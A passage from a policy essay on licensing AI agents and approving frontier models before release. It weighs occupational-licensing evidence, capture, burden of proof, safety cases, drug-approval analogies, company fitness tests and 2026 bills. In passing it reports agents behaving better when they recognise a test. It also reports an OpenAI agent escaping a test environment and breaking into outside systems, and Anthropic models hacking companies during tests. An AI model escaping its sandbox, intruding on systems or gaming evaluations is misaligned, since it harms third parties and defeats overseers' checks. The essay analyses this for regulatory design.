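The fourth premise compares harm prevented with benefit lost, and the best data on this comparison come from occupational licensing. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) studied occupations that some states license and others don't. Licensing an occupation raised wages by 15% and reduced employment by 29%. Customers valued licensed workers more highly, but this offset only about 80% of the rise in prices. Overall, licensing reduced the value that workers and customers got from the occupation by about 12%.

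Other studies often find little improvement in quality. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) used transactions from a large home improvement platform and found that stricter state requirements went with less competition and higher prices, but not with more satisfied customers. *The Industry Costs and Benefits of Occupational Licensing* (Plemmons, Deyo and Rhine, 2026) examined 38 occupations and 15 million American establishments. Licensed industries had fewer establishments per person, more employees per establishment, and generally no higher ratings.

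*Appendix C* by the Institute for Justice, an American group that campaigns against licensing, lists 29 studies of how licensing affects quality. Five find a positive effect, three a negative one, nine a mixed one and twelve none. One of the five positive studies, *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020), found that American laws introduced between 1900 and 1940 that required midwives to hold a licence reduced maternal deaths by 7% to 8%.

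The evidence on costs probably applies to AI better than the evidence on benefits. Customer ratings would hardly reflect a rare disaster. Kleiner and Soltas also assume that licensing has no effect on third parties, such as people walking past a building site, and those effects are the main reason to license dangerous agents. They estimate, by extrapolation, that licensing does more good than harm in the occupations that every state licenses. The fourth premise is therefore plausible for a few very dangerous kinds of agent, but the record of occupational licensing counts against it for ordinary business agents.

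### Capture by the industry

An industry may also shape a licensing scheme for its own benefit. Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. He predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to control entry. His examples included the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. In trucking, the number of federally licensed carriers fell for decades while freight grew and applicants sought more than 5,000 new certificates a year.

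Economists now call this regulatory capture, although Stigler's article never uses the phrase (Carrigan and Coglianese, *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*). According to a retrospective in ProMarket, Stigler overclaimed. Newer evidence supports a more moderate version of his view. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) draws on 150 years of state and federal laws. States tended to license riskier occupations earlier, which is consistent with protecting the public. But in nine major occupations, the founding of a state professional association raised the chance of regulation by more than 20 percentage points within five years.

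An industry's support for licensing does not show that the danger is imaginary or that the rules will be good. The companies that asked for AI licences in 2023 may have been both worried about the technology and pleased at the thought of fewer competitors.

It is less clear which way AI companies would push the standards. Leland concluded that an industry that sets its own standards will probably set them too high. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the American AI policy group ARI, warns that developers could write rules that are too weak. Both could happen in the same scheme, because established companies would have reason to support paperwork that newcomers can't afford and to oppose limits on their most profitable models.

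ARI proposes that developers advise on the standards while the government keeps the final authority to set and enforce them. It also wants independent checks, and it would not let compliance protect a developer from lawsuits. These rules would make regulatory capture harder, but the government would still depend on developers for much of its technical knowledge, which is the main source of capture.

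### Large firms and newcomers

Licences can protect large companies even when nobody intends it. A $50,000 application would cost a company with $500 million in annual revenue 0.01% of that revenue, and a company with $1 million 5%. Conversable Economist (2022), discussing the economist Sam Peltzman's reading of Stigler, gives two examples of safety rules with this effect. Large drug companies can afford to prove that a medicine works much more easily than small ones can, and the American banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to close.

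The former communications chairman objects that, in his experience, radio licensing enriched licence holders and made them politically powerful. He also notes that unlicensed radio stations kept appearing because the equipment was cheap, and he expects the same with freely available AI models. He would have a new agency enforce standards for everyone's AI instead of giving a few companies "the golden ticket of a federal license".

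One reply is to exempt small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal would cover only the largest developers, perhaps five to ten firms in the United States, so a start-up could grow for years before the rules applied to it. The exemption works less well for operators, because a small firm with a powerful agent may be unable to pay for any harm the agent causes.

Political pressure doesn't always favour large firms. Stigler describes American oil quotas that let the smallest refineries import 11.4% of their daily input and the largest 3.8%. A regulator could reduce the advantage of size more directly by charging fees that rise with revenue and by setting lighter requirements for firms whose agents can do little damage.

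### False assurance and delay

A licence may make customers less careful. In the worked example, the weaker test reduces the number of dangerous firms from 500 to 450. If customers' false confidence lets each dangerous firm do 11% more harm, total harm is about the same as before. With the better test, the harm from each dangerous firm would have to grow tenfold to cancel the improvement. False assurance is therefore mostly a problem with weak tests, which are the kind a regulator is likely to have.

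Customers may not be so easily reassured, since those on the home improvement platform responded more to a professional's reviews than to a verified licence. But customers learn little about rare failures from reviews, and most people affected by an agent may never look at reviews or licences. A regulator can state exactly what it checked, for instance that the wholesaler has enough insurance and a working payment cap, without calling the wholesaler's agent safe.

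Weak discipline makes the problem worse. According to Econlib's *Occupational Licensing*, licensing boards usually pursue unlicensed practitioners more zealously than they discipline licence holders, partly because professionals don't like to report each other. An AI regulator with a few large licence holders might also find it hard to suspend one.

Delay harms every safe applicant. Suppose an agent would be useful for three years before a newer one replaced it, and the licence takes a year. The safe firm loses a third of the benefit, which lowers the upper limits in the example from about 20 to 13 and from about 180 to 120. Because AI changes so quickly, a slow regulator could make an otherwise worthwhile scheme harmful.

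Loesel (2026) objects in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that government review before release would create a bottleneck, and that later administrations could misuse it. He prefers voluntary testing, in which developers share new models with a federal centre a few weeks before release. This would be faster and give the government time to respond to a threat. But a developer could refuse to take part, or could release the model despite a bad result. A regulator could instead let applicants start at once under tight limits and relax the limits later, which would reduce the delay while keeping the power to stop an agent.

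### Liability, disclosure and prohibition

The same premises can help a legislature choose between licensing and the alternatives. Liability alone works better when money can repair the harm, victims can identify the firm that caused it, and that firm can pay. Most of the harm the wholesaler's agent could do meets these conditions, so a licence would add cost for little benefit. SB 1047 relied partly on liability for much larger harms. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid them and let the attorney general seek damages.

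Licensing and liability can also work together. Licensing can exclude some firms that liability wouldn't deter, while the threat of damages gives licence holders a reason to take precautions that the regulator hasn't thought of. A scheme that protects licence holders from lawsuits removes that reason, so it needs much better tests or limits to compensate.

Disclosure alone works when the company knows the relevant facts and the people at risk can act on them. A business choosing between two agents could use published error rates. A hospital that an agent might attack can't protect itself by choosing a different agent, and no company can publish a failure rate it hasn't measured. A published safety plan can also be inadequate, and ARI reports that over the past two years all three leading developers have retreated from their own safety promises or found ways around them.

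The best argument for disclosure is that governments still know too little to design a licence. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier regulation should, at least for now, mainly aim to reduce uncertainty about the risks. Disclosure reduces some of that uncertainty with less burden than a licence, and a legislature can add a licence later. Replacing a licence with disclosure may be harder. Carollo and colleagues found that states eventually replaced more than half of their occupational certification and registration policies with licensing, but seldom repealed a licence. However, if the harm could come suddenly, waiting to learn more is also risky.

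Prohibition makes sense when one dangerous firm could do so much harm that no available test or limit is good enough. In the worked example, a ban is better than the weaker test once *H* is more than 20 times *B*.

A ban has one practical advantage over a licence. Officials need to determine only what a system can do, not what its developer or operator intends. They still have to define the banned abilities, and Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that experts dispute which properties make a model dangerous. A ban also rules out every safe use of the systems it covers and, like a licence, doesn't stop people who ignore the law.

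Better tests or limits would weaken the case for a ban. When *H* is 100 times *B*, a ban is better than licensing with the weaker test and no limits, but worse than licensing with either the better test or limits that hold the harm to a tenth. A legislature that accepted the four premises could therefore ban a kind of agent at first and license it once the better test or such limits became available.

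## Approving each model before release

Under approval before release, nobody may offer a model to customers or the public until the authority has approved that model.

Five choices determine how strict such a scheme is:

- who tests the model
- what standard the model has to meet
- whether the developer must prove the model safe or the government must prove it dangerous
- what happens if the government misses its deadline
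- whether the developer's own use of the model counts as release

One lenient choice can undo the others. Rigorous tests achieve little if the developer may release the model anyway once a deadline passes.

### The proposals and their status

Two American bills drafted in 2024 served as templates for this approach, though neither became law. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published a model bill under which a new federal agency would issue permits for the most dangerous systems, with a quick exemption for clearly harmless ones. In December, a group of senators introduced S.5616, which would have set up an office in the Commerce Department to review frontier models for extreme risks.

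Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who wrote the 2023 licensing outline, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* that September. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of the most powerful models would have to take part before their models could enter interstate or foreign commerce, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). Legisletter's *S. 2938* puts the fine for refusing at $1 million a day or more.

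The bill requires developers to take part in the tests but not to pass them, so a bad result would not by itself keep a model off the market. Nextgov's headline suggests otherwise. The stated purpose is to give Congress data for later decisions, and within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, an analysis by MIRI, a research institute that fears AI could cause human extinction, notes that the recommendation could include licensing.

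Two stronger proposals appeared in December 2026. Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy released a discussion draft of their SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff announced his MONITOR Act the next day, in a release carried by the same service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes MONITOR as a full licensing regime for advanced models but rates SAFE as the stronger bill overall.

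| Proposal | Who tests | What must happen before release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Department of Energy | The developer takes part in the tests | Senate bill, sent to committee in September 2025 |
| OpenAI's blueprint | A federal testing centre and private assessors | An evaluation, but the evaluator has no veto | Company proposal of June 2026 |
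| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer and Lawler) | National Security Agency | A 30-day review with one possible extension | House proposal, not law |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside companies | The model meets federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary does not block it | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | The regulator approves the model | Senate bill, just introduced |

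Other politicians have suggested similar powers. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter plan includes federal approval for high-risk systems (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*).

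The Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which improves the chances of some bill passing. But President Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, and SAFE has one Republican sponsor.

### Who tests, and against what standard

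Under SAFE, government evaluators would work inside the AI companies, which would make it harder for a company to choose what outsiders see. Evaluators on site can ask why a test was rerun or what happened to an earlier version. However, they would rely every day on the staff they are supposed to check, and some would probably hope to work for the company later.

MONITOR, like the FRONTIER Act in the House, would instead use independent verification organisations, which are private bodies licensed by the government. Schiff argued in September for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). OpenAI's blueprint also assumes a new industry of private assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of the blueprint, questions this choice because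 there are only about five frontier developers. It suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry serving so few companies. I would add that losing one of five customers would hurt a private tester financially, which could make it less independent.

The standard is harder to write than the list of testers. SAFE would have the government set safety standards and would let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous, but neither provision defines a passing test result. A legislature could set a maximum failure rate. In the 30 days that the American AI Security Act allows, testers could complete 720,000 trials by running 1,000 copies of an agent around the clock on one-hour tasks. If every trial succeeded, the 3/*n* rule would put the failure rate below about one in 240,000.

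That figure holds only if the trials resemble real use and the agent doesn't behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. The choice of test matters too, since GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra ranked in opposite orders on OpenAI's and AISI's tests. The regulator therefore needs the power to change its tests, and probably to keep some of them secret, so that developers can't train for them.

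### Who has to prove what

Tests often can't settle whether an agent meets a legal limit on failures, and the decision then depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the law allows an agent to fail in at most one task in 10,000, and the developer presents 3,000 trials without a failure. By the 3/*n* rule, the failure rate is below about one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, which doesn't show whether the agent meets the limit.

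If the 3,000 trials produce no failures or only one, neither side can prove its case, so the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. The authority refuses the model if the developer has to prove compliance, but the model goes on sale if the government has to prove a breach. The developer would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to prove compliance. Two failures in the 3,000 trials would be enough to prove a breach, because an agent exactly at the limit would fail twice or more only about 4% of the time.

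Under MONITOR, the developer is in the weaker position because it can't release the model until the regulator approves it. SAFE seems to combine the two rules. The developer must meet a federal standard, but the Secretary decides whether to block a model and presumably must give reasons. Maloy, the Republican sponsor, said that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

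A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, and that Politico published in October 2026, would let the government block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The criticism seems right when nobody can verify an agent's goals, because officials will then usually have worrying test results but no proof of imminent disaster.

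Putting the burden of proof on the developer also has a drawback. Nobody can currently prove that an agent has good goals, so an authority that required such proof would refuse every model, in effect banning them all. The rule is workable only if developers can prove something else that is good enough.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. British law has required one for every offshore oil platform since the early 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The operator writes the case and can't run the platform until the regulator accepts it. The regulator doesn't have to think of every possible accident, because a gap in the argument counts against the operator.

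The case starts with a claim, such as "the purchasing agent will not break into a supplier's computers". The developer divides this into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe the main arguments a developer could use for AI:

- **Inability:** the agent isn't skilled enough to break in.
- **Control:** the agent might be skilled enough, but it can't reach the supplier's computers, or a monitor would stop it.
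- **Trustworthiness:** the agent could break in but wouldn't.

They add that developers might one day rely on advice from other AI systems that have proved credible, but for now developers would have the same problem verifying those systems.

The easiest safety argument to check is that a model is unable to cause serious harm, and a few years ago this was enough for almost every model. It no longer works for hacking by the strongest models, since OpenAI itself rated Astra "critical" for cyber capability. The argument that a model is trustworthy depends on tests that evaluation awareness undermines. The remaining argument is that controls would prevent the harm, which an official can check by attacking the barriers. A regulator who takes the burden of proof seriously will therefore approve a model together with the limits around it, and the approval should lapse if someone removes those limits.

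The structure also shows how doubts add up. If a case depends on four independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, it has only an 81% chance of being sound.

Developers can also write a safety case without seriously looking for hazards. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that a competently prepared safety case would have revealed the danger. The people who wrote the case had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. An AI developer that has already announced a launch date has at least as much reason to start by assuming that its model is safe. The regulator needs its own staff to look for hazards missing from the safety case, and they need access to evidence that the developer left out.

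### Use inside the company

A developer may use a new model for months before release to write code, handle confidential data and help train its successor. A rule that applies only to public release doesn't cover these uses. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill applies only to use in commerce, a term that includes sales much more clearly than a company's own experiments.

SAFE would go further by having evaluators test models before internal deployment too. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

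Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something similar on 30 November 2026. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), his outline includes risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally. The government could block models it considers unsafe. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. The outline is much stricter than the draft Politico had published six weeks earlier.

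The problems that Anthropic's internal review of Mythos Preview missed and the attacks during AISI's exercise are both reasons to require approval for internal use. But it is hard to decide when internal use begins, because training produces many intermediate versions and engineers try many of them. Research would nearly stop if each version needed a safety case. A workable rule would probably require approval before the developer gives a model a new power, such as unsupervised access to the internet or to the code that trains its successor. Officials could check that such access was off until they had approved it. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for approval regulation, requires approval before large-scale training begins and again before deployment. The first approval comes before there is a model for anyone to steal or misuse, but officials can judge only the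 developer's plans and security because there is nothing to test yet.

### The comparison with drug approval

In 2023, Gary Marcus recommended review like that done by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the director of the White House's National Economic Council made the same comparison in May 2026. The comparison is attractive because the FDA refuses some products, and drug companies pay for large trials to satisfy it.

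A drug trial gives the drug to some patients at random and compares them with the rest. If the groups are large enough, a difference between them is probably due to the drug. The result stays useful because a pill taken five years later contains the same molecule as the pill in the trial.

Even so, drug trials miss rare harms. A late-stage trial often has 300 to 3,000 patients. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, the 3/*n* rule puts its frequency below about one in 1,000, which could still mean thousands of cases among millions of patients. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after approval, because the drug raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The FDA relies on reports after approval to find such problems, and an AI regulator would have to do the same.

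AI testers can do things with an agent that drug testers can't do with a patient. They can run it hundreds of thousands of times, and they can return it to the same moment and change one fact, as AISI did when it replayed the attack by Mythos 5.

The comparison with drug approval fails on the question of what the regulator has approved. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell concluded in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI badly. The product is hard to define, nobody can reliably estimate the probability of the worst harms, those harms may spread from one system to another, and several companies share the work of building and running a system.

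An agent's test results, unlike a drug's, go out of date when the developer retrains the model or the wholesaler connects the agent to another account. An agent can also recognise that it is being tested and behave better until the test ends.

Medical devices that use AI can change after release, so the FDA lets a manufacturer submit a plan that lists the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, changes within it don't need a new application. A regulator of AI agents could treat retraining the same way. New tools are harder to cover, because operators add them and the developer may never hear about it. Approving the model can't settle whether the wholesaler's agent should have access to a bank account.

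The regulator's workload also depends on whether updates need their own review. If five developers each release a new model every three months, officials have 20 reviews a year, and at 30 days each, one or two would be under way at any time. If each developer released an update every two weeks and every update needed its own review, there would be 130 reviews a year, with about 11 under way at once.

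The gradual increase in exposure may be the most useful part of drug approval to borrow. Companies try a new drug on a few dozen people, then hundreds, then thousands. A developer could likewise start with a small number of supervised customers and win wider release by showing a good record. This would produce evidence from real use, which tests before release can't supply, while a failure could still harm only a few people.

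### When the government misses its deadline

If the authority hasn't decided in time, a statute can either allow the model's release or block it until the authority decides. The American AI Security Act and OpenAI's blueprint both allow the release. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that this makes the blueprint's requirement only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every frontier release. A government opposed to the scheme could disable it by cutting the agency's staff, without repealing the law.

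The blueprint is weaker still because the evaluator can't block a model's release even when it finishes the evaluation on time. The evaluation still has some value, because a developer that released a model after a bad result would have to justify that decision in court if the model then caused harm. But the blueprint states liability for severe harm only as a general principle, and the institute considers turning that principle into a workable standard the hardest task left.

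The United States once approved new drugs by default too. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In September 1960 an application for thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe, reached an FDA reviewer named Frances Kelsey. She found the safety data inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60-day period each time. In November 1961 doctors in Germany linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress required the FDA's explicit approval before any new drug could be sold.

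Kelsey stopped the drug because she could restart the clock as often as she needed. With a single 60-day extension, her time would have run out in January 1961, ten months before the warning from Germany. The American AI Security Act allows only one extension. This protects developers from an official who never stops asking questions, but the same limit would have defeated Kelsey, whose questions were justified.

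Delaying a model's release can also do harm. An official who approves a harmful product may face a public inquiry, while hardly anyone notices the benefits lost to a slow review. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* supports mandatory vetting but warns that unpredictable decisions would slow innovation and undermine trust in advanced models. Deadlines help, but they can also rush reviewers. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs the FDA approved just before its deadlines later had more safety problems than other drugs. FDA staff disputed the data.

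A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a late model has a 2% chance of being dangerous, and a finished review would catch half of all dangerous models. Releasing it without the review adds a 1% chance of harm that the government could have prevented. Finishing the review takes eight more weeks, and there is a 98% chance that the public loses eight weeks of benefit from a safe model. Waiting is better if

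0.01 × harm > 0.98 × 8 weeks of benefit

which means that the harm must exceed about 784 weeks, or 15 years, of the model's benefit. If the backlog grows and the wait reaches a year, the harm must exceed about 98 years of benefit.

The 2% and the catch rate are guesses, since nobody knows the real figures. Still, the result suggests different defaults for different models. If the government's decision is late, a model that can at worst waste its operators' money should go ahead. A model with strong hacking or biological skills should wait, especially if its developer plans to publish the weights, since nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

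If a model is approved automatically when officials miss the deadline, a developer gains by answering questions slowly or overloading reviewers with documents. The review period should therefore start only when the application is complete and should pause while officials wait for an answer. If a missed deadline instead counts as a refusal, the developer needs some way to force a decision, such as a court order telling the authority to decide by a certain date.

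## Judging whether a company is fit to hold a licence

A careful company and a reckless one can run the same approved model. Under licensing law, officials usually try to tell them apart with a fitness test, in which they assess the competence, honesty and resources of the applicant and the people who control it. Officials can't observe intentions directly, so they examine facts that tend to accompany good or bad intentions, such as who owns the company and whether it has misled a regulator before.

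### What officials examine

| Element | What officials check | Hidden fact it stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Who holds the shares and the votes | Whose intentions will direct the agent |
| Record | Past incidents, penalties and lost licences | Whether the company takes care when nobody is watching |
| Competence | The experience of managers and supervisors | Whether staff would notice a serious error in time |
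| Resources | Capital, insurance and spending on safety | Whether money trouble will tempt the company to skip precautions |
| Governance | Who can overrule the chief executive or stop an agent | What the company will do when safety costs it money |
| Candour | Whether earlier reports to regulators were true and complete | Whether the company is hiding failures now |

A company's record is more useful for refusing applicants than for admitting them. Suppose 20% of applicants are careless, and that each year a careless firm has a 10% chance of a serious incident and a careful firm has a 1% chance. A careless firm has a 59% chance of going five years without an incident, so a clean five-year record lowers the probability that an applicant is careless only from 20% to 13%. At least one incident in those years raises it from 20% to 68%.

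Governance is hard to judge from documents. On paper, OpenAI's board had full power over the chief executive. In November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He was back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

Officials can test a company's candour only where they can learn the truth some other way, for example by comparing the wholesaler's error reports with its bank records. These checks are worthwhile because an authority will get most of its information about an agent from the company that runs it.

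### What a bank has to show

Banking has one of the most developed fitness tests. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issues charters, which are licences to operate as a national bank. The federal rule, *Organizing a national bank or Federal savings association* (eCFR), requires the OCC's approval before anyone sets up a national bank, and again before an existing one changes the purpose of its charter. A similar rule for AI could require a new licensing decision before a developer of office assistants starts selling hacking agents.

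OCC rules require at least five people to organise the bank. They submit a business plan and a director's oath, and the agency checks their backgrounds using the procedures in its *Background Investigations*. It considers whether the managers are competent, the capital is adequate, and the bank is likely to make a profit and operate safely. The OCC generally refuses applicants with poor business plans. Successful applicants first get preliminary approval, usually with conditions, and the board must choose competent senior executives before the approval becomes final. The OCC can also block the hiring of particular officers.

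British and European regulators apply a "fit and proper" test to individual directors and senior managers. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority looks at honesty and reputation, competence, and personal financial soundness. The European Central Bank also asks whether a director has enough time for the job and whether the board as a whole knows enough about banking.

These tests have failed in the past. In 2010 the British regulator approved Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister with little banking experience, as chairman of the Co-operative Bank. Three years later the bank was £1.5 billion short of capital. Much of the shortfall came from loans the bank had acquired before he took over, but he was poorly equipped to find the problem.

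The ownership check failed more seriously in 1981. The US Federal Reserve let a group of Middle Eastern investors buy a Washington banking company after they assured it that BCCI, a foreign bank, would have no control. The investors were in fact holding shares for BCCI, which regulators in several countries closed for fraud ten years later.

Fitness tests are hard to evaluate because nobody sees how rejected applicants would have performed. According to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, about 13% of the more than 1,000 American banks founded between 2000 and 2008 failed, compared with about 5% of small established banks. The new banks had all passed a fitness test, so the test did not remove the extra risk of being new, though it may have kept out worse applicants.

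### Checks on people with dangerous access

Laboratories and nuclear plants apply similar tests to individual employees. In the United States, anyone who handles especially dangerous pathogens must first pass an FBI check for disqualifying facts, such as a serious criminal conviction. For the riskiest of these pathogens, the laboratory must also assess each person's suitability, both before and after granting access. Nuclear plants examine criminal and credit histories, order psychological assessments, test staff at random for drugs and alcohol, and train them to report colleagues' worrying behaviour.

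The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an army scientist authorised to work with anthrax, posted the letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before he could stand trial. A panel of psychiatrists later found that his medical history should have disqualified him, but the people responsible for his access had not put the information together. Entry checks can miss such people, and behaviour may change afterwards, so continued observation matters.

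An AI authority could limit these checks to the few employees who can copy a model's weights or remove an agent's limits. This would cost much less than vetting a whole company and would address theft and sabotage by insiders, which a check on the company's owners could easily miss.

### A charter for every AI company

Representative Pramila Jayapal published the framework for a National AI Charter Act on 1 October 2026 but has not yet introduced it as a bill. Every AI company would need a charter modelled on those of national banks and would have to renew it every ten years. A new federal authority would decide on companies worth less than $1 billion, while Congress would have to approve larger ones.

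The framework relies heavily on governance and candour. According to Broadband Breakfast, executives would certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. Each board would include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate, and an independent chief safety officer would report to the board. Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* reports that a company could lose its charter for especially serious misconduct.

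An executive who sincerely but wrongly certifies that an agent is safe has not committed perjury. Even when investigators can show that the statement was false, prosecutors have to prove what the executive knew. A 2002 law requires American chief executives to certify their companies' accounts. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive tried under that law, although five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in a huge accounting fraud.

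The three board members could ask awkward questions and learn of problems early, but they could not outvote a larger board. They would have more influence if the charter also let the safety officer halt an agent until the full board had met.

Jayapal would also forbid a company to own both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on. According to Saxena (2026), in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*, she said Amazon Web Services would have to choose between its cloud business and its AI systems. A cloud provider with no stake in a developer might be more willing to cut it off after a serious incident. However, a developer without a rich parent company would have less money to pay for precautions or damage, so this rule could reduce the resources that a fitness test assesses.

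The framework doesn't define "AI company". If the term covered every business that runs an agent, the kitchenware wholesaler would need a charter and a union representative on its board, which would be excessive for a firm whose agent orders stock.

### A public list of developers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is less strict about ownership. As introduced in July, it would bar large developers from building, releasing or operating a frontier model unless they file a current disclosure statement and pay a fee. Developers would have to register if, over the previous three years, they had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

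The bill would require a privately owned developer to name everyone who holds 5% or more of it or did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer would have to name only owners of 50% or more, though American securities law already requires most holders of more than 5% of a public company to identify themselves. The Commerce Department would publish a list of the developers that have filed. It is unclear from the bill whether the public would also see the owners' names.

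This is registration rather than licensing, because the bill's registration rules give officials no grounds for refusing a statement. The penalty for failing to file is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. That yearly total is about 1% of what the smallest developer covered spends on AI in an average year, so the threat of a court order to comply may matter more.

A developer could spend $5 billion on a frontier model and stay off the registry if it had no revenue. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a commentary from the Canary Institute, proposes extending the registry to every developer above the bill's computing threshold, which would close this gap. It also notes that the bill gives officials no power to issue subpoenas or demand documents. Without that power, they would struggle to discover that a named shareholder was holding shares for someone else, as BCCI's investors did.

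These details may change. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, published a summary of a revised version on 19 November but had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### Good companies with unreliable agents

A company's good character may be weak evidence of how its agents will behave. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into several systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. Neither developer appears to have wanted the intrusions. Both had expert staff and plenty of money, and either could probably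 have passed a fitness test the month before.

Suppose careless or dishonest companies cause 40% of the expected harm from a certain kind of agent, and flaws in the agents cause the rest. A fitness test that prevented half of the companies' share would reduce the total by 20%, and a perfect test would reduce it by at most 40%.

The company and its agent cannot be assessed entirely separately, though. OpenAI deliberately left safeguards off during its evaluation, and a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left their test environment connected to the internet. A useful competence check would therefore cover who confirms that the internet is disconnected before a test begins, as well as the staff's qualifications.

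Candour also matters after an agent fails. Hugging Face reported the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI took responsibility five days later. A regulator assessing OpenAI's fitness would want to know when the company's staff first suspected that its own agent was responsible.

### Sales and newcomers

A company that is fit to hold a licence may later be sold to an owner who is not. Its staff, safety plan and insurance may stay the same while the people giving the orders change. A ten-year renewal is far too slow to deal with this, since a company sold in its second year could operate for another eight before anyone reconsidered its charter. The FRONTIER Act would require a new statement by the date a frontier model changes owner, so officials would learn of the sale but could not use the filing to stop it.

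Bank law generally requires a buyer to notify the regulator before taking control of a bank, which gives officials time to object. The OCC's *Becoming a National Bank* describes "shelf" charters, which let investors qualify in advance to bid for failed banks. An AI authority could likewise keep a list of approved buyers, so that a bankrupt developer would not have to choose between a long delay and selling its models to the highest bidder. A notice requirement for AI developers should also cover the sale of a model's weights, because a buyer who gets them may not need the company.

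New companies have no record to judge. Requiring one would keep them out permanently and protect established firms for little gain in safety, because a clean record only weakly distinguishes careful firms from careless ones. When the OCC proposed charters for financial technology firms in 2017, it planned to look at the experience of a firm's managers, its capital and its business plan, according to the National Law Review.

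Managers' experience is a weaker guide to a company's fitness when the company operates AI agents. If a newcomer started under tight limits, the authority could judge it on how it operates its agent, which is better evidence than its founders' careers.

### Vague standards and political choices

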